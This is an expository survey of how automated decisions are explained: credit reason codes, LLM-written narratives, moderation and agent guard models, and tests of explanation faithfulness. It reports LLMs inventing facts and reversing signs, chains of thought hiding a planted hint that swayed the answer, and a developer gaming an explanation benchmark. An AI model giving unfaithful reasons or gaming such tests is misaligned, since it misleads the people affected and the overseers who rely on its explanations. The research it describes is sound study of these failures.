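The results also exposed a bias. For both Black students in the table, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction included a higher LSAT score and being white, so the network took race into account for these students. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the decision could have changed.

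For the suspended account, we only need to check the other three rows of the first table. A known device would have lowered the score to 20, and a known country would have lowered it to 10. Either change would have kept the account active, and if each changed fact counts as one unit of distance, the two are tied for nearest. A program that returns only one counterfactual would have to pick between them arbitrarily. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, since the nearest change may be one the person can't make.

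The tie matters to the user because a notice that gives only the top reason would mention the country, which has the larger Shapley contribution (35 against 25). The user might conclude that they can't use the account until they fly home, when logging in from their old phone would also have avoided the suspension. Whether logging in from that phone now would restore the account depends on the platform's rules.

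A contribution can also differ from the number of points that a change would save. Subtracting the device's 25 points from 60 leaves 35, but the model's score for a known device is 20, because the bonus for the combination disappears too. If the platform suspended accounts at 30 points, a reader who relied on the subtraction would wrongly conclude that the account would have been suspended even with a known device.

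The threshold doesn't affect the contributions. The device gets 25 and the country 35 whether the platform suspends accounts at 40 points or at 15. But at 15, a known device would no longer have prevented the suspension, while a known country still would have. Counterfactuals can change with the threshold because they explain the decision, whereas Shapley attribution explains only the score. The difference matters for systems like Stripe's, where each business can choose its own risk setting.

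### From contributions to reason codes

A list of contributions would be of little use to most recipients. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), even legal experts found several computed explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information. Lenders therefore convert the contributions into reason codes, standard phrases such as "length of credit history". They group related inputs, calculate a contribution for each group, rank the groups that counted against the applicant, and keep the top few. The US rules set no fixed number, but according to the CFPB's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

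*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) works through these steps for a model of credit card defaults. The six researchers, all at the US bank Wells Fargo, used simulated data on 50,000 customers, with ten inputs modelled on credit bureau records. They rejected anyone whose estimated risk of default was above 25%. Their reference case combined the 75th percentile of each input and had a risk of 1.6%.

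One rejected applicant had a risk of 85.8%. When each input was counted separately, the four largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31%), the total amount past due (29%), the length of the credit history (27%) and the number of accounts at least 60 days late (17%). Three of these four reasons are about missed payments. After Nair and colleagues grouped related inputs, late payments accounted for 76% of the difference and the length of the credit history for 30%, while the applicant's balances offset some of the total. The notice could then give two distinct reasons.

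The lender has to group related inputs before calculating their contributions, because grouping them changes the results. Adding up the separate contributions of the three late-payment inputs gives 4.55 on the model's scale, but treating them as a single input gives 4.48, and the contribution of the credit history rises from 1.57 to 1.79. Grouping also avoids some impossible combinations of inputs. If an applicant has used half of their credit limit, replacing only that percentage with a reference applicant's would produce a record in which the balance, the limit and the percentage contradict each other.

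Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use this last example to explain why they keep balance, limit and percentage together. Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on simulated credit records in which they knew every applicant's true risk. They sorted the inputs into six groups, so each comparison takes 64 runs of the model. They compared each rejected applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, rather than with an invented reference case, and averaged the results. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of the rejected applicants, and revolving credit (credit cards and other borrowing up to a limit) for 26%.

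At first, they had drawn the 50 applicants at random from those who had just passed. When they instead used the ones most similar to the rejected applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of reference applicants affected the stated reason more often than the model's errors did.

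The table shows one applicant whose leading reason changed. This person had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on one account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The contributions are in log-odds, where adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default.

| | Random applicants who just passed | Similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
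| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, including three other groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The random applicants used as much of their credit as the rejected applicant did, so borrowing could not explain the difference, but many of them had no late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late, so borrowing was the main difference between them and the rejected applicant. Listing several reasons would not fully solve the problem, because revolving credit counts slightly in the applicant's favour in the first comparison, so it would not appear on that notice.

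According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the methods for selecting reasons in the official commentary on Regulation B include comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparisons with all applicants. The commentary does not specifically address grouped Shapley attribution. A lender could therefore probably defend a notice based on either comparison, so it is important for the lender to fix its method of choosing reference applicants in advance and record it. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison produced the more convenient reason, and an auditor who reran the calculation would find no error in the arithmetic.

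A correctly calculated reason can look strange, as the credit history row shows. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but length of credit history was the second-largest reason in the comparison with random applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a short history lowers the risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A US notice could just say "length of credit history", and this applicant would probably assume that 24 years was too short.

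Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should prevent such results by forcing the model to follow the patterns experts expect, such as risk falling as a credit history gets longer. They also object to models built from decision trees, because the estimated risk can jump between two almost identical applicants, and they think this is impossible to justify to the applicant who is refused. Gradient-boosted models have this problem too, although Nair and colleagues concede that the jumps may be small when a model combines many trees.

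A factor can contribute heavily to an applicant's score without being strong evidence of their real risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much evidence each group of factors adds to the rest of the applicant's record. For rejected applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 on average to the difference in score but added only 0.19 of new evidence of default, partly because late payments and recent credit applications already reveal much of the same financial stress. They stress that the two figures have different uses. A reason code should be based on the contribution, because it explains the score. The added evidence is closer to what the lender would need to justify using the factor at all.

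Sudjianto and Burakov also acknowledge gaps in their method. Swapping whole groups keeps the balance, the limit and the percentage used consistent with one another, but they did not check whether the mixtures of one person's late payments and another's borrowing were realistic. With many more than six groups, the calculation would need approximations that they did not test. The method also calculates contributions only for whole groups. A contribution from "revolving credit" could mean that the applicant's balance was too high, the limit was too low, or they had used too much of it, and the method does not identify which of these the notice should name.

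## How are the reasons put into words?

The simplest way to turn a contribution, such as +1.14 from "revolving credit", into a sentence is to look up a fixed phrase for its reason code. A newer way is to have a language model write a short narrative around the numbers. If a language model made the decision, it can write the reason itself. Each method can introduce mistakes that were not in the decision or the calculation behind it.

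### Fixed phrases and learned reasons

A lender that uses fixed phrases keeps them in a table. Software copies the phrases for the top reason codes into a letter, which might read, "We are unable to approve your application. Principal reasons: number of late payments; length of credit history." Applicants with the same codes get the same words, and an auditor can check every possible phrase in advance.

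People can introduce mistakes when they write the table that matches each code to a phrase. If the table translates the code for revolving credit as "balances too high", the letter will be wrong for every applicant whose real problem was a low credit limit. A vaguer phrase avoids this error but doesn't tell applicants what the specific problem was, as with the applicant whose 24-year-old account counted against them. If the table has no phrase for the true reason and the lender picks the nearest one, the lender is doing what the CFPB warned against in its 2023 circular.

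Before language models could write fluently on almost any subject, researchers tried using examples to teach software to give reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) did this with Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog past cars and across floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate similar remarks for any situation in the game. They then used its sentences to train a neural network of a kind developed for machine translation. Given a move and the board before and after it, the network produced a sentence in the style of a human player, such as "I waited because a car was coming."

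The network's sentence matched the grammar's rule for the situation 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. People also found the network's sentences more satisfying than the alternatives, which included those of a robot that only announced its moves ("I will move right").

But the network never received the values that the game-playing program used to choose its moves, so it would have produced the same sentence for two programs that made the same move for different reasons. Ehsan and colleagues wanted the explanation a person would probably have given for the same behaviour, and acknowledged that it might not reflect how the program had decided. Their accuracy figures therefore measure whether a sentence suits the situation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

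*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) trains the decision model itself to give the reason. The paper compares this to training a loan officer, who learns from a supervisor both which applications to reject and what reason to give. Ordinary training data pairs each application with a decision, and TED adds an explanation, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". The simplest version combines the decision and the explanation into one label, trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label, and then splits the prediction back into its two parts. The output for a new applicant might be "Reject" and "insufficient salary".

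This design prevents the classifier from combining an approval with a reason for rejection unless someone did so in the training data. The lender also knows every reason the system could give, because the system can't invent new ones. In tests on two artificial datasets, one about tic-tac-toe and one about loans, Hind and colleagues found that the explanations were highly accurate and that adding them did not make the decisions less accurate.

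"Accurate" here means the predicted explanation matched the one in the data. Suppose most of the low earners in the training data live in a few postcodes. The classifier could learn to predict "reject, insufficient salary" from the postcode, and would then give that reason to a well-paid applicant from one of them. A loan officer may also have written "insufficient salary" on an application they rejected for something else. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about training on explanations written by people applies to both cases, since the system learns what a good reason sounds like without having to base its decision on that reason.

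### Narrating a calculation

A language model can describe an applicant's own figures, compare them with other people's and suggest what to do next. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tests how accurately models do this, using four public datasets on German loan applicants in the 1970s, Saudi employees who might quit, Portuguese students who might fail their final year, and American law students who might fail the bar exam. The researchers trained a scoring model on each dataset and assigned high scores an unfavourable decision, such as refusal of a loan or promotion. They then calculated Shapley contributions for 100 people in each dataset who had received that decision, and had five language models explain the decisions.

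Each prompt began by describing the data and explaining what a contribution means. It then listed the person's details beside the averages or distributions for accepted people, followed by the predicted risk, the threshold and, in order, the three inputs with the largest contributions. The language model had to explain the risk, the ranking of the three inputs and whether each had raised or lowered the score, and to say what the person should do next. It could use at most 250 words and could not quote the contributions themselves.

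Claude Sonnet 4.6 began its explanation for one German applicant with the score, a "70% likelihood of credit risk" against a threshold of 25%. It called the length of the loan "the single strongest driver of the denial", because the applicant had asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged around 18. It gave the low balance in the applicant's current account as the second reason. It said the third factor, credit history, "actually worked in your favor". It advised the applicant to request a term closer to 18 months and perhaps a smaller amount.

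To check a narrative like this, the researchers had to turn it back into data. They gave it to another language model, which had no access to the original contributions. For each of the three main inputs, this model recorded the rank, sign and value stated in the narrative. The sign is the direction of the effect, for or against the person. A program then compared these records with the contents of the prompt and calculated, separately for rank, sign and value,

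accuracy = correct statements / inputs for which the narrative made a statement

Suppose a second narrative about the same applicant put the account balance ahead of the length of the loan, presented the credit history as a point against them, and gave no figure for the balance. Two of the three ranks would be wrong, so rank accuracy would be 33%. One sign would be wrong, so sign accuracy would be 67%. Value accuracy for these inputs would still be 100%, because the formula ignores missing statements. A separate measure records whether the narrative mentions each input. The model that reads the narratives can make mistakes, but 94 of the 100 records that the researchers checked by hand were completely correct.

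The table gives the average error rates across the four datasets.

| Narrating model | Wrong value | Wrong sign | Wrong rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Large | 5.0% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 7.1% | 23.8% | 27.2% |

The two most expensive models made the fewest mistakes. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so newer models would probably do better. But a lender that keeps its customers' data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small models got about a quarter of the signs wrong.

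The signs were in the prompt, like the values, so the models only had to repeat them. They made mistakes when a sign went against common sense. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no current account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

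These errors are worse than their frequency suggests, because surprising reasons are often the most useful. If a narrator had reversed the sign for asthma in the pneumonia model described earlier, its sentence would have seemed sensible to doctors and hidden the model's fault.

Models also made things up when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three main inputs pointed towards passing. The researchers had set a low threshold to get enough cases, so a student with a predicted risk of only 10% had to take remedial classes. An accurate narrative would have cited the threshold, but both Mistral models sometimes presented strengths as weaknesses, with phrases such as "you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini changed some of the facts, writing that Saudi employees with outside job offers "have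 had limited external offers" and basing its explanation on that.

A narrative can get full marks for value, sign and rank and still contain claims that nobody has checked. The narrative for the German applicant got full marks, but nobody had run the model on an 18-month loan to see whether it would have been approved, which would have taken a counterfactual search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". That may be why lenders care about balances, but the scoring model had only found a pattern in old data, and its calculation contained no such reason.

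### Who gets the worse explanation

Sign errors can affect some groups more than others, even if the narrating model doesn't use group membership. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini counted it against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so GPT-4o mini gave the most important input the right sign for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men.

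To find the causes of such gaps, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated the narratives in three versions. One included attributes such as sex, age, race or health, one left them out, and one swapped an attribute and kept everything else the same. The scoring models had not used these attributes, and the prompts stated this. Relabelling the younger Saudi employees as older barely changed how often GPT-4o mini got the sign of their main input right (34% before, 32% after), so the age label was not the cause.

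Other differences did come from the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it used up some of the 250 words. Narratives that contained it covered 11% of the applicant's details beyond the three main inputs, compared with 24% for the others.

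GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and 2% of those for students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions falsely claimed that health had affected the outcome. In a US credit refusal, a similar claim would break the rule that limits reasons to factors the model scored. GPT-4.1 also used less positive vocabulary for boys than for girls, and relabelling a girl as a boy was enough to produce the difference.

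Removing the attributes from the prompt eliminated most of the differences caused by labels but did not prevent the sign errors. It also made GPT-4o mini invent facts about job offers more often, in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6. The differences between groups stopped being significant only when the researchers both removed the attributes and used one of the two most accurate models. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences.

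### Reporting votes to a moderator

A model that explains a decision has less room for error if it only has to report what a log contains. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built to help volunteer moderators on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. The system uses several small language models, each trained on one community or one type of rule violation. Each of these "experts" votes on whether moderators should remove a comment, and the system combines the votes, in some versions giving more weight to the experts that seem most relevant. It logs each expert's vote and confidence, and a larger model, GPT-4o, then turns the log into a short summary.

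One sample summary begins "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus". The next part shows the moderator that the leading expert was "Civility and Respect", with a weight of 0.35, and that two of the five experts supported the recommendation. A third part, headed "Trace", gives the decision ("REMOVE"), a confidence of 0.58, and the words "go back to your country" and "lmao" from the comment.

The researchers checked 120 summaries by hand and found that all reflected the log correctly. That is a good result, although a system with a true error rate of 2.5% would still pass such a check about one time in twenty. The result also suggests that language models are more reliable when they copy a record than when they interpret it.

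The experts' votes cannot confirm that the quoted words influenced the decision, because the experts answer only "True" or "False" and their votes do not show which words they responded to. GPT-4o is instructed to pick passages that "likely led to the moderation outcome", so its selection is an informed guess. A moderator who sees these words under "Trace", next to the real decision and confidence, could easily mistake them for part of the record.

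### When the deciding model writes its own reason

The model that decides whether to intervene can write its reason before the verdict, like a chain of thought, or afterwards, when the reason can no longer influence the verdict.

Bluesky, a social network, has a moderation policy that a language model can read in full. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) asked several models to apply it to 4,000 posts and to support some of their verdicts with quotations. Guard models for AI agents give reasons in other forms. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that checks an agent's proposed action against individual rules. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that reasons about each action before it fills in a structured verdict. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) created a test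 in which a guard sorts proposed actions into three categories.

| Study | What the model gives | Reason before or after the verdict? | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | A label, then an explanation with policy quotes | After | The labels, and how well the quotes supported them |
| Chen and colleagues | A safe or unsafe label, a list of violated rules and a text | Rule checks before, text after the checks | The labels and the lists of rules |
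| Gu and colleagues | Reasoning, then a verdict with ten fields | Reasoning before | The verdicts, in the headline result |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | One of three labels | The label serves as both | The labels, and the outcomes of whole tasks |

### Quoting the policy after the verdict

Majumdar and colleagues gave each model a post along with Bluesky's policy, which they had assembled into 177 rules. The model first returned a label, such as "rude" or "no moderation", and a confidence rating. In a second message, the researchers asked for an explanation of two or three sentences and exact quotes from the policy. Although the field for the explanation was called "EXPLANATION", they told the model not to describe its reasoning or the alternatives it had considered, and to "State only the justification for your final conclusion."

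One post insulted Christ, and then its readers, in crude sexual language. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, labelled it intolerant, citing the attack on Christian sentiments. Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled it rude, citing the crude language. Either reason would make sense to the person who wrote the post and could be the basis for a removal notice.

When these two models chose the same label, they tended to cite the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. Two of the researchers judged which model had better supported its label in each disagreement, and their agreement with each other was only modestly better than chance.

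These results suggest that the quotes generally fit the labels. But a model that chose a label first and then searched the policy for a matching passage would produce the same pattern. This is a real possibility, because when the researchers gave the models shorter versions of the policy, including one that contained only a definition of each label, 95% to 96% of the verdicts stayed the same. So for most posts, a model didn't need the detailed rules to reach its verdict, even if it later quoted one.

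Software can easily check whether a quote appears word for word in the policy, which catches invented rules. Deciding whether a real rule applies to the post takes judgement. Neither check can show that the rule influenced the verdict.

### A label as a reason

The shortest reason a guard can give is a category. In the test by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, the guard receives a user's request, the current state of the screen and an agent's proposed next action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Unrelated actions are harmless, while unsafe ones could, for example, delete data or weaken security. Both labels lead to a block, but a guard that confuses them has given the wrong reason, and the test counts this as an error. The best guard labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly.

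The two labels also give a blocked agent different information. "Unrelated" suggests going back to the task, and "unsafe" suggests finding another way to do it. But neither label identifies the file or setting at risk. In 45 complete tasks, each with a safe solution, an agent working alone finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28.

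### Checking one rule at a time

ShieldAgent can name the rule that an action breaks. A language model first reads policy documents and rewrites them as logical rules. In one example, the software company GitLab forbids users to access, modify, delete or share confidential information without authorisation. One of the resulting rules is

(confidential data AND NOT authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete data

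When an agent is about to delete data, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion. It uses searches and smaller models to decide whether the data is confidential and whether the deletion is authorised, then runs code to find out which rules the action would break. It outputs a label, the violated rules and an explanation. For this action, it might return "unsafe", the rule above and an explanation that the agent tried to delete confidential data without authorisation.

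Errors can occur at each step. The rule covers only deletion, so the other forbidden actions need separate rules. The description of one of its conditions, "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", could mean either that the user has permission or has given it. If ShieldAgent misjudges whether the data is confidential, the code will apply the rule correctly to false information.

The list of violated rules can also differ from the reasons for the block. Each rule has a weight, which training adjusts. ShieldAgent compares two versions of the situation, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does not. The probability of each version is proportional to

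exp(Σ θᵣ)

where the sum is over the rules that the version follows and θᵣ is the weight of rule r. ShieldAgent allows the action if its probability minus the probability of not acting is at least ε, a limit that the operator sets.

Suppose the agent is about to break the deletion rule, and no other rule applies. If the rule's weight is 2, acting has a probability of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 and not acting has 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525, a difference of −0.05. With ε set at −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the action when the weight is 2 and allows it when the weight is 0.1, although the agent breaks the same rule. If an action breaks two rules with these weights, ShieldAgent will list both, but the rule with weight 2 accounts for nearly all of the decision.

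Chen and colleagues tested the lists of rules separately from the labels. On their main benchmark, ShieldAgent labelled 90% to 92% of cases correctly and found 88% to 93% of the violated rules, depending on the type of attack on the agent. They also gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked it directly for a label and the violated rules. It labelled 73% to 76% of cases correctly but found only 31.5% of the violated rules. A guard's accuracy on labels can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on reasons.

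The score for rules measures only how many of the real violations a guard finds, so a guard that listed every rule in the policy would score 100%. None of the metrics assesses the text on its own, so a misleading description of a correctly identified violation would not lower ShieldAgent's results. The researchers also gave the guard's feedback to a working agent. On GitLab tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. The feedback evidently helped, but this test can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of better verdicts.

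### Citing the record

A rule identifies what an agent did wrong, but it may not identify the evidence. Gu and colleagues designed StepSafe for long tasks, in which an action may be dangerous only because of something that happened many steps earlier. Before each action, the guard writes brief reasoning and then a structured verdict to continue, ask the user a question or stop. The verdict's other fields include the constraint at issue, the likely harm and the source of the unsafe pressure. The "evidence" field cites the earliest record that supports the verdict.

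Suppose an agent is preparing a report on a company's staff. At step 3, it opens a file stating that salary data must stay within the company. At step 9, it is about to email the report, salaries included, to an outside consultant. StepSafe might return the verdict "stop", with the release of private data as the harm and step 3 as the evidence. Without that citation, a reviewer would have to search the whole history for the instruction.

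The guard writes its reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect the verdict. But the evidence field is part of the verdict, and Gu and colleagues list it last. If the guard fills in the fields in that order, it has already chosen to stop by the time it cites a record. The record could then be support found after the fact, much like the quotes from Bluesky's policy.

Training also shapes what the guard writes. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the example tasks with the type of violation, the first step at which the risk was visible and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Part of the training rewards the guard for choosing the right action at the right time, and another part encourages it to write reasoning that agrees with the labels. As with TED, the guard learns to give the reasons supplied with the examples, and any mistakes in the labels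 can carry over.

In the main result, StepSafe's verdicts scored 53.0 across five benchmarks on a measure that combines catching unsafe actions with leaving safe ones alone, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open model. A guard can score well on this measure and still cite the wrong record. Researchers could use the labels to check the citations directly, by comparing the step a guard cites with the step at which the risk first became visible. Even a correct citation would not show whether the guard would have stopped the agent without that record.

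## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness?

If a guard cites a record as its reason for stopping an agent, a researcher can delete the record and run the guard again to see whether it still stops the agent. Most tests of faithfulness work in a similar way. Researchers can rarely see the true basis of a decision, so they change the input and check whether the system responds as the explanation implies it should. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to report faithfulness tests whenever they use a chain of thought to interpret a model. But an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

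### Deleting the stated reason

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two tests for explanations that highlight part of a text. Suppose a moderation model gives a post a 0.90 probability of breaking the rules and highlights an insult. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls without the insult:

comprehensiveness = p(whole post) − p(post without the insult)

If the probability drops to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.70, which suggests that the model depended heavily on the insult. Sufficiency measures how much probability is lost when the insult is all that remains:

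sufficiency = p(whole post) − p(insult alone)

If the insult alone gets 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A low figure is good here, because it means the model needed little else.

An explanation that highlighted the entire post would usually do well on both tests, so the length of explanations has to be limited. When a method ranks words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then average the results. For comparison, they also run the tests on words ranked at random, because deleting any half of a text can change a decision.

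A deeper problem is that a post with words removed, or a lone insult, is unlike the texts the model learned from, so the probability may fall because the input looks strange. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit this. The researchers added a program that detects fragments created by the test and changes the model's output only for them. On a set of clinical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65 for words picked at random, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. An auditor who looked only at the test results would have thought the explanations were much better.

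An attribution puts a number on each input's contribution, so researchers can test it more strictly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed changing the inputs in many ways and comparing the predicted change in the score with the actual one:

infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here f(x) is the model's score for the case, I is a change to its inputs, φ is the list of contributions, and E means the average over all changes. For yes-or-no facts, Iᵀφ is the sum of the contributions of the facts that change. A lower value is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

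The fraud model described earlier gave 60 points to a login from a new device in a new country. A known device would lower the score by 40 points, a known country by 50, and both together by 60. Baseline Shapley attribution gave the device 25 points and the country 35, which underestimates the effect of each single change by 15 points but adds up to the correct effect for both. The table compares these attributions with LIME's contributions and with the number of points each single change would remove.

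| Contributions of device and country | Infidelity, changing one fact at a time | Infidelity, all three changes equally likely | Infidelity, changing both facts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley: 25 and 35 | 225 | 150 | 0 |
| LIME: 30 and 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Single changes: 40 and 50 | 0 | 300 | 900 |

A different method scores best in each column. Yeh and colleagues prove the general result that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes. If the test removes one input at a time, the best contributions are the points that single removals would save. If it removes groups of inputs with a particular set of weights, the best contributions are Shapley values. A developer can therefore make almost any of these methods look good by testing it with the changes it was built on, so an infidelity score means little unless the developer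 also reports which changes the test used.

Yeh and colleagues also measured stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, because a lender that sent every applicant the same reason would get a perfect stability score.

### Changing the input and reading the explanation

A self-explanation may use words that are not in the input, so deleting the words it cites may not be possible. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) adds words to the input instead. If the new words change the decision, the new explanation should mention at least one of them.

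In one example, a model had to judge whether a caption about a man in a black suit supported or contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the caption did neither. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which makes sense, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation failed because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the decision.

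Atanasova and colleagues trained a program to find words that change a model's decision when added to the text, and counted how often it found a change that the explanation did not reflect. The count depends on how well the program searches, so it doesn't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. An added word might also change the decision indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare but did not check.

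In their second test, the researchers built a new input from the explanation. A model had judged that a caption about people talking outside a building did not show whether they were having a chat before work. It explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. The stated reason therefore led to a different decision, which is similar to failing a sufficiency test. This test works only when software can turn the explanation into an input, which was possible for at most 45% of cases in the dataset containing this example.

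Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that an explanation can easily cheat on the added-word test by repeating the whole input, since it then never leaves out the word that mattered. A lender could do the same by listing every item in the application as a reason for refusal. The test also ignores the size of an effect. A word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% counts because it changes the decision, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

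Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They calculate the impact of each added word as

impact = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change, and the sum is over all the answers. The final score is the correlation between a word's impact and whether the explanation mentions it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an explanation that repeats everything earns no credit.

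The two scores can give very different impressions. On a set of common-sense questions, the explanations left out a decisive word in 24% to 32% of cases, the best result on any of the three datasets. But the correlation was below 0.1, because the explanations were long and repeated much of the question. Even the improved score only checks whether the word appears, so an explanation that mentioned it in a nonsensical argument would still get credit.

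*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to concepts, such as a patient's age, instead of single words. It estimates how much each concept affects the model's answer and compares this with how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a cause.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a more basic objection. It argues that tests of this kind only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the decision and the explanation came from the same internal computation. This is a good reason to be cautious when an explanation passes. The objection matters less when an explanation fails, because if adding "blue" changed the decision and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision, whatever happened inside the model.

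### Planting a cue

Researchers can also plant an influence that a good answer should not depend on, and see whether the model admits to using it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask it again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
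3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

A judging model scores the chain of thought 1 if it acknowledges the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Searching for the word "professor" would not be reliable, because a model may mention the professor in passing after reaching its answer some other way. The judging model isn't fully reliable either, and agreed with the researchers' own judgements 80% of the time.

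The test has an unusual advantage, which is that the researchers know one thing that affected the answer, because they put it there. But a model that admits to using a planted hint may still be silent about other influences. Zaman and Srivastava also object that a chain of thought can omit a hint because it is incomplete, without being unfaithful. To test this, they had models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would acknowledge the hint:

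faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For one small model, the chance rose to almost 0.9 with 16 attempts when the hint came from a professor. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that explanations often left out the professor because they were incomplete.

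This is a weak defence of a stated reason, because the affected person usually gets only one explanation. If 2 of 16 attempts acknowledge the hint, the score with eight tries is 0.77, but a person who reads a single explanation has a one-in-eight chance of learning about the hint. Every short explanation leaves something out, but a hint that reversed the answer is among the factors that mattered most.

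Zaman and Srivastava argue more convincingly that a chain of thought can fail this test and still contribute to the answer. They took chains that had failed and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains in many of their setups, and for 60% in one. Siegel and colleagues say an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness if the decision also depends on the text of the explanation. Only text that comes before the decision can have causal faithfulness, so the three-dot test doesn't work on a refusal letter, which is written after the decision.

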